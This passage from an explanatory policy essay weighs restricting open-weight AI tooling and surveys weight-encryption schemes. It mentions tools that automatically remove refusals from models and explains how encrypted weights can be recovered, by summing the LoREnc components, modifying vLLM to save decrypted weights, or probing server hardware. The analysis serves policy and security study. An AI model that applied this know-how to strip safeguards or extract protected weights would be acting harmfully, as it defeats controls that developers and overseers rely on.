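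Restricting these tools would also harm legitimate users far more than restricting DeCSS did. Universities, hospitals and small companies use inference engines to keep private data on their own machines. Quantization lets people without expensive hardware run AI models, and LoRA helps them adapt models to languages that large developers neglect. Restrictions would hurt these users most, while well-resourced attackers would write their own versions of the tools.

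Defenders need them too. In *Be Ready Before the Attack*, Boudier (2026) explains that commercial models were no help to Hugging Face after the July intrusion because investigators have to give a model large amounts of real attack material, which safeguards can mistake for an attack. Boudier works for Hugging Face and has an interest in promoting open models, but the problem is plausible. Tse and colleagues add that testers can imitate attackers more realistically with the same public tools.

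In the US, a broad restriction would also face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export restrictions on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. The DeCSS ruling shows that this protection has limits. A ban on a program with one main use is much easier to defend than a ban on a library with thousands of uses.

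The case against restriction seems much stronger for inference engines, quantization code and ordinary LoRA libraries. These tools do enable misuse, but a ban would be easy to evade and would affect mostly honest people.

Tools that automatically remove refusals are a harder case. They have a narrower purpose than a LoRA library, and the number of modified models rose sharply after one of them appeared. But removing a refusal isn't in itself a crime, and researchers use the same tools to test safeguards. A platform could reasonably decline to host them or require users to identify themselves. A criminal ban would need a workable exemption for researchers, and it wouldn't affect the thousands of modified models already online.

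### Weights that only approved software can open

Tooling would be much easier to control if the weights didn't work without it. A developer could encrypt a model and give the key only to approved software, which could log requests, apply filters or block fine-tuning. People could still download the file, but it would no longer be an open-weight model in the usual sense.

Parts of this already exist. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes an encrypted version of Safetensors, a common file format for weights. The encrypted version works with vLLM and Hugging Face's main software library, and someone who copies the file without the key can't use it. It is designed for companies that want to distribute closed models to chosen customers.

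The weights are exposed once they are decrypted. A processor needs usable numbers to calculate with, and the owner of a computer controls its memory. vLLM's code is also public, so an authorised user could change it to save the decrypted weights. If one user posted a copy anonymously, the scheme would fail for everyone, much as one person's leak ended Meta's control of LLaMA.

*LoREnc* (2026) tries to avoid ever handing over the original model. The developer removes part of each table of weights before distributing it and scrambles the adapter to match. An authorised user gets a key that supplies what is missing:

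altered weights + scrambled adapter + key = original weights + adapter

Suppose one original weight is 0.40 and the adapter adds 0.02. The user might receive 0.25 in the altered file, 0.07 in the scrambled adapter and 0.10 in the key, which add up to 0.42. The user never sees 0.40, so the original model stays secret. But a user who can read all three numbers can add them and save 0.42, the weight the adapted model uses. LoREnc therefore protects a company's base model better than it prevents misuse of the adapted one. Its main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model tiny by current standards.

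A stronger approach keeps the key inside an enclave, a part of the processor designed so that even the computer's owner can't read it. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) puts a small set of especially influential weights there. The rest of the model is inaccurate without them, and the model's owner can update it by changing only the protected weights. The paper leaves large language models for later work.

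Physical access weakens such protections. *CloakLM* (2026) warns that when a company runs its model on rented machines, someone near the server could attach a device to the link between the server's components and reconstruct the weights from the data passing through. A misuser running a model at home would already have the physical access needed to try this.

Developers could also publish something other than the weights. TaylorMLP releases coefficients that give the same answers as the original model and lets the developer slow the model down for unauthorised users. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) presents a way to recover the hidden weights. Cryptographers also have methods for computing on data without decrypting it, but these are still far too slow for a large model on ordinary hardware.

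Özcan and colleagues called weight encryption an early-stage technology in July 2025, and that still seems fair. It could already help a company share a model with a few trusted customers. For a public release, the developer would have to trust every authorised user's hardware, and would give up much of what makes open weights useful. Without the developer's permission, a volunteer couldn't add support for the model to llama.cpp, make a smaller copy or fine-tune it for a neglected language.
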